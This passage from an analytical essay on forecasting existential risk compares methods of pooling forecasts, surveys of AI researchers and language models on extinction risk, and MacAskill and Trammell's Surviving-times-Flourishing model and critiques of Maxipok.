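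That mean can be calculated without the simulation. The computer drew each step independently, so the mean of the products is the product of the average answers, apart from small differences due to chance and missing data.

Drawing the steps separately also assumes that a respondent's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixed forecasts contain at least one 10%. Mixing would make sense if each forecaster were likely to be right about some steps and wrong about others, but it makes less sense if they disagree about something that affects every step, such as how competently people will respond to danger.

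When a reader raised this problem, the author recalculated the results with each respondent's answers kept together:

| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step drawn separately | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Drawing the steps separately cut the arithmetic mean almost in half but had a smaller effect on the headline figure, a geometric mean of odds. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so swapping answers between people doesn't change the average logarithm. A geometric mean of probabilities would therefore stay the same, and odds are close to probabilities when both are small. The author found that the answers were somewhat correlated but did not think this undermined the conclusion, which is reasonable for the headline figure but not for the arithmetic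 mean.

The essay also contrasts the 1.6% with a "naive" estimate of 18.7%, which the author got by averaging the answers to each step and multiplying the averages. Those averages were also geometric means of odds, which a few very confident answers can push close to 100%. For example, answers of 99.9% and 10% give 91%, while their arithmetic mean is 55%. With arithmetic means at every step, the naive estimate would have been about 9.7%. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from using the same average at a different stage of the calculation, rather than from accounting for uncertainty that other forecasters had ignored.

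The author's main reply was that readers should pay less attention to any single number and more to the spread. An average may not match any actual case, so it can be a poor basis for decisions. The best policy for a low-risk world may differ from the best policy for a high-risk one, and neither may suit a world with the average risk.

Uncertainty about the size of a risk is a good argument for research. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and a safeguard that prevents it costs 5. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10, so we should buy it for 5. But if we can find out the true risk first, we can buy the safeguard only when the risk is 19%. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, so the information is worth 2. If we were certain that the risk was 10%, research into its size would be worth nothing. The spread of possible risks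 therefore affects how much we should pay to learn more, but someone who has to decide without learning more needs only the mean.

The survey also can't show how much of the respondents' uncertainty could be reduced by research. One respondent might give a step 50% because they think alignment will turn out to be either very easy or very hard, which research could help settle. Another might give the same 50% because they think success depends on chance events that nobody can predict. The simulation measures how much 42 people disagreed, not how uncertain a well-informed person should be.

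### Pooling the forecasts of several people

Combining several people's estimates of the same quantity is called *pooling*. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which one expert gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and you have no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. With two forecasts, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean. In larger groups it is the middle forecast, so it doesn't change if the most extreme forecasts become more extreme.

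One advantage of taking the geometric mean of experts' odds, rather than their probabilities, is that the combined probabilities that an event will and won't happen always sum to 100%. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of these is about 3.2%, and the geometric mean of their probabilities that it won't happen, 99% and 90%, is about 94.4%, so the two results sum to only about 97.6%.

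The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla has recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it has performed well on questions with known answers. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also did best in an analysis of 847 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

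These differences are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each method by more than switching from the worst method to the best. On the 330 most recent questions in a similar analysis, the three scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094. The geometric mean of odds also tends to be more extreme than the arithmetic mean, which helps if the group is underconfident, as Metaculus forecasters used to be. When Sevilla pushed both averages towards 0% or 100% by whatever amount worked best for each, their Brier scores were the same. The geometric mean of odds still did slightly better on a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Nobody has been able to test any of these methods on existential catastrophes.

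Sevilla also gave a theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds, which is that it gives the same result whether we pool before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two people give an event 10% and 50%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1, so the geometric mean is 1/3, or 25%. They then see evidence that should triple anyone's odds, and move to 25% and 75%. These pool to 50%, which is also what we get by tripling the pooled odds of 1/3. The arithmetic mean gives two different results, 56% if we triple the odds of the original 30% average and 50% if we average 25% and 75%.

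Supporters of the arithmetic mean reply that the evidence should also change how much we trust each person. Suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance otherwise. Then the person who gave the event 50% should have given the evidence a 40% chance of appearing, and the person who gave it 10% should have given the evidence a 24% chance. The first person predicted the evidence better, so their forecast should now get more weight than the second person's, in the ratio 5 to 3. With those weights, the average of their updated probabilities, 75% and 25%, is 56%, which is also the result of averaging their original probabilities equally and then updating.

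The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ most when an expert gives a very small probability. If one expert gives 10% and another 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the second expert changes their answer to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.3%. Sevilla considers this an advantage, because the second expert may know something the first does not.

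Ord considers the geometric mean's sensitivity to very low probabilities a danger. He compares a certain gain of 10 with a gamble that pays 500 if an event happens. If one expert puts the event's probability at 10% and another at 0.1%, the gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and about 5 using the geometric mean of the odds. If the second expert said one in a billion instead, the gamble would be worth less than 10 under the geometric mean even if the prize were a thousand times larger. That seems wrong to Ord if the expert who said 10% might well be right. Under the geometric mean, a single forecast of exactly 0% would also make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

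Others answered that a well-calibrated forecaster would say "one in a billion" only with overwhelming evidence. Ord replied that scientific experts often reach such numbers by running a calculation, without allowing for the chance that their model is wrong. The right method therefore depends partly on whether an extreme forecast reflects knowledge or overconfidence, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

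He also gave an example in which every kind of average fails. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to A, B and C, one card each, and the king wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. Anyone holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win, yet any average of the two forecasts is 50%. To pool the forecasts correctly, you have to know what information each person used.

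Even with the arithmetic mean, we have to average the right quantity. In another of Ord's examples, two experts give an institution a 10% and a 0.1% chance of failing each year. Averaging these gives 5.05%, which implies an expected lifetime of about 20 years. But if one of the experts is right and we don't know which, the expected lifetime is 505 years, the average of 10 and 1,000. It is safer to calculate the result we care about separately for each expert and then average.

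Sevilla has since accepted that no single rule suits every case. He recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts from people who have already considered one another's arguments. If some forecasters are badly calibrated, he would exclude them or use the median.

### Pooling the answers to Carlsmith's questions

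Ten people in the table of estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers gave a number for all six steps. We can multiply each person's answers and pool the ten products, or average the answers to each step and then multiply the averages. The last two columns show the results without Thorstad, whose product is the lowest, and without Kokotajlo, whose product is the highest.

| Method | All ten | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
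|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the average answers | 5.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Arithmetic mean of the products | 10.6% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| Median of the products | 4.3% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean of the products is almost twice the product of the average answers because the same people tend to be pessimistic about several steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at least 75% to every step except feasibility, where Lifland gave 65%. Averaging each step first combines their high answers to one step with other people's low answers to the next, and gives 5.6%. We would expect the same mean from the resampling method in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, because it also mixes different people's answers.

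The arithmetic mean is higher than the median because the distribution is skewed. Kokotajlo's 44% and Lifland's 30% make up about 70% of the sum of the ten products, and seven of the ten are below the mean. If Kokotajlo's product were 99%, the median would stay at 4.3%, while the arithmetic mean would rise to about 16%.

Thorstad's estimate accounts for nearly all of the gap between the median and the geometric mean of odds. Without it, both are 5.1%. If he had given the alignment step 1% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would have been 1.9% instead of 1.5%, and the other three figures would each have changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who uses the 1.5% figure therefore relies heavily on his ability to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

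The arithmetic mean is the easiest average to interpret when making a decision, because it is the probability a reader should use if they think each of the ten people is equally likely to have the right overall view. But it depends heavily on the most pessimistic people, and falls by more than a third without Kokotajlo. A reader with good reason to trust some of the ten more than others should give those people more weight, rather than choose a type of average that happens to do so.

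The choice of people also affects the result. The table above omits Soares only because he used different steps. If we include him and use the totals that all thirteen people stated, treating his "over 77%" as 77%, the arithmetic mean is about 16% and the median is 3.5%. These people were not a random sample of experts, so we can't infer from either figure what experts in general believe.

### Averages from much larger groups

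In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked about the risk of extinction in three ways. One version was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only the next 100 years, and a third covered only cases in which humans could not control advanced AI.

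For the first version, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half gave 5% or less, but enough gave high probabilities to make the mean more than three times the median. Both figures are accurate, but a headline that used only one could make the survey sound reassuring or alarming.

We can't calculate a meaningful geometric mean of odds for these researchers, because their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and an answer of 100% has infinite odds. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* replaced 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%. Replacing 0% with 0.01% instead could give a much lower average, even though the respondents would probably have seen little difference between 0.01% and 1%.

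The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The choice of respondents can affect an estimate more than the choice of average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event about the subject, using a slightly altered version of the question asked of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and its median was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The change in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to attend such an event.

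Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question AI researchers had answered. He ran each model five times and averaged its answers. The median across models was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, so the choice between them hardly matters. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

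If the models were independent forecasters, their agreement would be impressive. The standard deviation of their answers was 4.6 percentage points, and with 241 independent answers the standard error of the mean would be only 4.6 / √241, or about 0.3 points. But the models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth about

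n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models would be worth about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth two.

Kauk does not treat the models' answers as independent judgements, because he thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes how they respond. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, which could mean that they assess the risk better or only that their training data overlap more.

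More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. This is harder to explain as simple repetition. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But expensive models may also differ in their training data and methods, so this is weak evidence that greater ability leads to a higher estimate. If the models' estimates do come partly from surveys of AI researchers, a forecaster who pooled them with the researchers' own estimates would count some opinions twice.

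## From the chance of survival to the expected value of the future

A probability of catastrophe, however carefully forecasters pool it, leaves out how good the future will be if the catastrophe doesn't happen. To include this, we weight the value of each scenario (v) by its probability (p), as in the opening table:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + ... + pₙvₙ.

A long list of scenarios makes it hard to compare broad aims, such as preventing catastrophes and improving the futures in which we avoid them. In Forethought's *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell reduce the list to two numbers. *Surviving* (S) is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The expected value of the future is roughly proportional to S × F.

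### Deriving the model

They first split an action's value into its effects before 2100 and its effects afterwards, which assumes that we can add up the value of different periods. They then set aside the earlier effects because they accept longtermism, which they take to imply that the best actions must have close to the best long-run effects.

Humanity either survives this century or does not, so the expected value of the long-run future is

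EV = P(survives) × V(survives) + P(does not) × V(does not),

where V is the expected value of the future in each case. This is still the general formula, with only two scenarios. Now assume that a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing. The second term disappears:

EV = P(survives) × V(survives).

People who survive this century could still die out later. Let L be the probability that they also survive a much longer period, such as the next billion years. Then

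EV = P(survives) × [L × V(survives both periods) + (1 − L) × V(survives only this century)].

MacAskill and Trammell assume that almost all the value at stake lies in the very distant future. A civilisation that died out in the year 2300 would achieve almost none of it, so we can drop the last term:

EV ≈ P(survives) × L × V(survives both periods).

They also assume that nothing we do now can change L, and that L is the same for every action we are comparing. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same number, and dividing by it can't change which option is best. This leaves

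EV′ ≈ S × F.

EV′ is good enough for ranking options, but a forecaster who wants the expected value of the future has to multiply EV′ by L. If S is 80%, F is 10% and L is 50%, then EV′ is 0.08 and the expected value is 0.04.

To use the model to choose between actions, we must also assume that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, a higher chance of survival would lower the expected value.

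MacAskill and Trammell say that humanity fails to survive if, by 2100, something has all but guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of the best feasible future, at the forecaster's 99.99th percentile. The initial definition counted only a future worth exactly zero as a failure to survive. Even a takeover by misaligned AI is unlikely to meet that definition, so nearly all current work to prevent catastrophes would count as work on Flourishing. With S at 80%, treating near-zero futures as worthless changes the total of 0.08 by at most 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002.

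### The size of the two problems

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with Surviving (S) at 80% and Flourishing (F) at 10%, so that S × F = 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008. The gain from a point of Flourishing is therefore eight times the gain from a point of Surviving.

They prefer to compare solving the same fraction of each problem. S is 20 points short of 100%, and cutting that shortfall by 1% raises S by 0.2 points, a gain of 0.0002. F is 90 points short, and cutting that shortfall by 1% raises F by 0.9 points, a gain of 0.0072. The second gain is 36 times the first, because a point of F is worth eight times as much as a point of S and F rises by 4.5 times as many points.

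The ratio is the same if we solve each problem completely. MacAskill calculates that removing all existential risk would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising F to 100% would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

The table adds the three other pairs of inputs that MacAskill and Trammell use to show a reasonable range:

| S | F | Value of a point of F, relative to a point of S | Gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall of S | Gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall of F | Ratio of the two gains |
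|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

In the last row, Forethought printed the gains from removing each shortfall completely, which are 100 times as large, but the ratio is right.

Each ratio is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. With S at 80% and F at 10%, the odds are 4 and 1/9, so the ratio is 36. Ord's comparison of two independent risks follows the same rule. The ratios vary so much because odds change very quickly near 0% and 100%. For example, moving S from 95% to 99% and F from 5% to 1% multiplies the ratio by about 27.

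MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and, allowing for their uncertainty, think the problem of non-flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving. MacAskill adds that the expected ratio could be larger than a forecaster's median if extreme values have a meaningful chance of being right.

But to decide which problem is larger, a forecaster who is unsure which row is correct should average the gains from solving each problem before taking the ratio. Suppose the forecaster thinks the three rows other than the one with 80% and 10% are equally likely to be correct. Solving the problem of not surviving would gain 0.175, 0.0025 or 0.0001, for an average of 0.059. Solving the problem of non-flourishing would gain 0.325, 0.9025 or 0.9801, for an average of 0.736. The second average is about 12 times the first, whereas the average of the three rows' ratios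 is about 3,400. The result is much lower mainly because of the row with the lowest ratio, the only one in which preventing a catastrophe gains very much. Even someone who gave 90% probability to the last row and 10% to the first would get a ratio of only 52.

### Where surviving ends and flourishing begins

The ratio also depends on which futures count as not surviving. A limit of 0.1 percentage points is very strict. In the opening table, the average future after an AI takeover was worth 0.05, which is fifty times the limit. In a footnote to the *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that, awkwardly, some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive, while others count as survival with a low F. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that boundary blurry. They also think some people should be trying to improve the futures that humans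 would not control.

The next table applies different boundaries to the four invented scenarios. Their values already allow for extinction after 2100, so F does too.

| Scenarios that count as not surviving | S | F | S × F | Ratio for equal percentage cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, human-caused catastrophe and lock-in | 70% | 0.50 | 0.350 | 2.3 |
| Takeover and human-caused catastrophe | 85% | 0.43 | 0.365 | 7.5 |
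| Takeover only | 90% | 0.42 | 0.375 | 12.6 |
| None | 100% | 0.38 | 0.380 | No limit |

If every future had the average value for its scenario, the 0.1-point limit would put us in the last row, where nothing counts as a failure to survive. Moving the boundary hardly changes the total, which falls only from 0.38 to 0.35 even if we treat all three bad scenarios as worthless. But it can make the ratio as low as 2.3 or arbitrarily high.

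This matters less when we compare particular projects. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to the open future adds 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.0045, however we label takeovers. Someone choosing between a project to prevent takeovers and one to prevent lock-in can work out the value of each from the original list of scenarios, without deciding which one is about survival.

### Forecasters who expect a catastrophe

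The argument for Flourishing is weaker for people who think survival is unlikely. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill says that it fails for anyone who assigns a very high probability to doom. In the model, removing all existential risk multiplies expected value by 1/S, while perfecting the surviving futures multiplies it by 1/F, so flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. If F is 10%, existential risk has to exceed 90% before survival becomes the larger problem.

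One commenter, Seth Herd, objected that the chance of survival is far from its ceiling, because anyone who looks at AI risk in detail should find it hard to defend a probability of disaster below 10%. Ben West replied that MacAskill's example already assumes a 20% risk. Even if we use the 77% that Soares gave for Carlsmith's question as the total risk this century, an F of 10% still makes non-flourishing 2.7 times as large a problem as non-survival, though that difference is easily outweighed if survival is easier to improve. With the same risk and an F of 50%, non-survival would be more than three times as large a problem as non-flourishing.

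Suppose the future is immensely valuable if we survive and worth almost nothing if we don't. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that a project's value still need not be proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival, because projects can also change how good the future is if we survive. The essay adds that someone who assumed it was proportional would not go badly wrong.

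### Which worlds get saved

Multiplying S by F gives the right total even if survival and flourishing are related, because F is an average over only those worlds that survive. But the product can be misleading about the value of *raising* S. It implies that each extra point of survival probability is worth F, which is true only if the worlds we rescue would be as good, on average, as those that would have survived anyway. MacAskill and Trammell think rescued worlds would usually be worse. A world that needs rescuing probably has a high risk of catastrophe, and whatever made the risk high may have made other things go badly too.

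They give an example with two equally likely states of the world:

| State of the world | Probability | Value of the future if it survives | Risk of catastrophe | Probability of this state and a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 50% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Badly run | 50% | 1% | 38% | 19% |
| **Average or total** | **100%** | **10%** | **20%** | **20%** |

Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not intervened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that we live in the badly run world is

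P(badly run | catastrophe without us) = (0.38 × 0.5) / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%.

The expected value of the future we have saved is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell compare this with the 10% in the table and conclude that raising S is about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

The drop is larger if we use their own definition of F. The 10% is an average over both worlds *before* we know which will survive. Of the 80% of cases that survive, 49 points come from the well-run world and 31 from the badly run one, so

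F = (0.49 × 19% + 0.31 × 1%) / 0.80 = 12%.

A rescued future is thus worth less than a sixth of an ordinary surviving one. Using 10% would also give the wrong total, because 0.8 × 0.10 is 0.080 and the true expected value is 0.096. The difference of 0.016 is the covariance term from the previous section, which is positive because safe worlds tend to be good worlds in this example.

MacAskill credits the idea to Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Trammell supposes we don't know whether human violence will eventually disappear or keep returning as wars and mass torture. The future could be very good if violence disappears, but bad if it keeps returning. Preventing a nuclear war would disproportionately save worlds where violence keeps returning. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average one.

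The two-state example shows the same difference. A project that removes a fixed fraction of all the risk reduces risk mostly in the badly run world, so the futures it saves are worth 1.9% on average. A project that lowers the risk by one percentage point in both worlds, as asteroid defence might, saves futures worth 10% on average. The discount on survival work should therefore vary by risk, and some risks may need no discount.

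West doubted that it applies to AI. His probability of doom depends largely on how hard alignment is and whether AI will rapidly improve its own software, and he thinks neither has much to do with how good the future would be. If he is right, dangerous worlds are no worse than safe ones in other respects, and we learn nothing about F from finding out that we prevented a catastrophe. MacAskill replied that we also learn that our action made a difference. In that case, alignment must have been possible but nobody else had solved it, which suggests a badly organised world.

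That is a reasonable reply, but the same evidence can also point towards a well-organised world. The 95% assumes that the intervention is equally likely to work in both worlds. Suppose instead that a safety technique prevents one in ten catastrophes in the well-run world, where companies adopt it carefully, and only one in a hundred in the badly run world. The probability that a catastrophe it prevented was in the badly run world is

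(0.19 × 0.01) / (0.19 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10) = 66%,

and the saved future is worth 7.2%. Technical solutions that need competent institutions could therefore deserve a much smaller discount than the original example suggests.

MacAskill and Trammell describe one way the worlds we save could even be better than average. We don't know how much capability a given amount of computation can produce. If the limit is very high, AI could become dangerous quickly, which would make a takeover more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also use the same efficiency to create much more value. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save the worlds with the most potential value. They consider the argument for a discount stronger, partly because they are unsure how closely the limit is related to either the risk or the value, but they admit that this is debatable.

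A commenter called Larks thought competition between countries and companies was a better reason to doubt the discount. Competition makes AI more dangerous, but it has also produced much scientific and economic progress, so a world with a single ruler might be safer but have a worse future. MacAskill was torn because he shares the preference for decentralised societies but doubts that their past success is good evidence of how they would do in a world with very advanced AI. For example, liberal democracies have done well partly because they are good at producing new technology, and that advantage could disappear once every society has access to the same discoveries.

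Nobody in this exchange offered data, and it would be hard to find any. The practical lesson for forecasters is to estimate F, the value of the future, separately for each kind of catastrophe they hope to prevent.

### From the size of a problem to its priority

A ratio of 36 means that we would gain 36 times as much by solving one problem completely as by solving the other. It doesn't measure how much another year of work on either would achieve. MacAskill and Trammell therefore combine the *scale* of each problem with its *neglectedness* (how few people and resources are already devoted to it) and its *tractability* (how much progress extra resources would produce).

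They roughly estimate that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times as neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say that neglectedness and tractability approximately cancel out. Taken literally, this makes extra work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable. Combining the extremes gives a range from 10 to 1,000. Yet they conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark" of priority, and MacAskill explains that he is too uncertain about tractability to be confident that Flourishing comes first. The evidence supports this modest conclusion better than it supports the multiplied estimate. If we replace their scale estimate of 100 with the ratio of 12 calculated above, the range runs from about 1 to about 120.

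The estimate for neglectedness rests on what ordinary people want. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on how much people will pay to lower their own risk of death. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to make a catastrophe that would kill them all 0.1 percentage points less likely. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think clear warnings would turn some of this demand into spending. They see no comparable demand for, say, putting resources outside the solar system to their best use.

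Rohin Shah disputed a related claim by MacAskill, that existential risk could be high only if there were a major failure of rationality. Shah thought such failures were normal for anything that requires foresight. David Mathers added that a company might race ahead because it expects its rivals to do so anyway. If Shah and Mathers are right, people could want very much to survive and still spend too little on survival, and the difference in neglectedness might be smaller than MacAskill and Trammell estimate.

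The same lack of demand is the first reason they doubt tractability. It may be easier to convince people that a danger is real than to make them care about something new. People might also oppose some proposals, such as legal rights for AI systems, out of self-interest, even if granting them were right. Reforms to space law or AI rights usually need governments to agree, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research.

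Timing is another difficulty. Some of the questions, such as who should control other star systems, will arise only after AI has become far more capable. Much more AI labour will be available by then, and work done today may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think that some of today's work could be very valuable even after discounting its value by 90% for this reason. But they note that new fields take years to build, and that work in the most neglected areas looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away, which meant August 2028 or later when they wrote.

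They give several reasons for optimism and find two most persuasive. First, a decade ago they were very sceptical about work on AI takeover, which then had almost no organisations to join or fund, but the field now has dozens. Second, early work can build a field before anyone knows which approaches are promising, and they think much of the early work on AI safety was valuable in this way.

They give less weight to a more general argument, that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves a tenth of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only a hundredth, so solving a tenth would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. For a problem ten times more tractable, a single doubling would nearly solve it. They therefore expect most problems that seem tractable at all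 to differ in tractability by at most about a hundredfold. Their upper estimate for the difference between Surviving and Flourishing is also a hundredfold, which would put the two at opposite ends of this range.

Critics have mainly worried about whether we could recognise progress. West found it hard to think of actions that would reliably make the future flourish. For example, giving digital minds rights could protect them from harm, but they might soon outnumber humans and take control. He often thought preventing extinction was one of the most reliable options. Another commenter, JackM, replied that a world of happy digital minds could be a flourishing one even if humans no longer ran it, and that survival is good only if the future turns out well. MacAskill agreed with the last point, but accepted that any particular attempt to promote Flourishing might not be robust.

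*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a similar problem with predicting effects. A space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent AI could have helped to write. If we can't tell whether an action will raise or lower F, a large possible gain from raising F gives us little reason to take the action.

The same essay also points out that the argument could prove far more than MacAskill claims. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ as much as a near-best one. With S at 80%, the ratio would then be about 4 × 10²⁰, and improving Flourishing would be the better priority even if it were almost impossible. A forecaster can always make Flourishing look more important by choosing a smaller F, and no observation so far can show whether 10%, 1% or 10⁻²⁰ is closest to the truth.

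## Futures of middling, negative or undefined value

Suppose every possible future were worth either 0 or 0.9, on the scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The expected value of the future would then be 0.9 times the probability that the future is not worthless, and reducing the risk of a worthless future by one percentage point would always add 0.009. A forecaster could rank actions by their effect on that risk alone. If the futures with mass death were exactly the worthless ones, the forecaster could equally use acute risk, the probability of mass death.

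The opening table meets neither condition, because its four scenarios have four different values and lock-in causes no deaths. Philosophers disagree about how closely the real future fits the simpler picture, and much of their debate concerns a rule called Maxipok.

### Maxipok and the dichotomy it needs

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but objected that many actions could affect it without preventing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply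 into very good and very bad ones.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argue that they do not. They begin by splitting the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. If doing nothing gives P₀ and K₀, and the action gives P₁ and K₁, then

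gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. The formula treats a future after an existential catastrophe as worthless. The strong world government described earlier has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, but Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

The rule would still give good advice if trajectory impacts were nearly always small. The assumption behind this is what MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*, which is that the value of the future will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other very high, whatever we do. We also have to assume that we can change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. MacAskill and Assadi accept these two further assumptions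 but argue against Dichotomy.

### Three defences of Dichotomy

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

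A more sophisticated version of this defence holds that people's selfish wants become easier to satisfy as they get richer, while there is always more good to do. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 10√x + 0.01y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They will spend up to 250,000 on themselves and everything else on doing good. Someone with one million would keep a quarter of it, while someone with a billion would keep only 0.025%. Even people with weak moral motives might therefore devote nearly all of a galaxy's resources to doing good.

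But some selfish wants have no such limit. Someone may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people want to be the richest person alive, they can compete for resources indefinitely. And people who do spend their wealth on their ideals may have the wrong ideals, and build endless temples to a god instead of helping anyone. The wealth argument therefore gives reason to think that future people will probably pursue some ideal on a vast scale, but not that the ideal will be good.

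Another defence is that value has a low upper limit. If a hundred billion people were living free, happy and varied lives on an unspoiled Earth, most of us would not accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that society is close to the limit, perhaps most futures in which humanity survives are too. However, the limit has to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that we have not already done so. An upper limit also makes the value of our actions depend on how much good exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which seems irrelevant to what we should do today.

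Suffering causes a bigger problem for this defence. Even if making a utopia ten times larger hardly improves it, making a hell ten times larger seems to make it far worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy planet is nearly as good as a future can get, but badness keeps growing with the resources devoted to it, the worst future could be 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Any probability of that future much above one in 10²² would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that a defender of Maxipok would be unlikely to welcome.

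The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. For example, if pleasure is all that matters, a civilisation that designs the most efficient possible source of pleasure might create thousands of times more value than one that merely lives well. On this view, the future of a civilisation without that goal is worth almost nothing by comparison.

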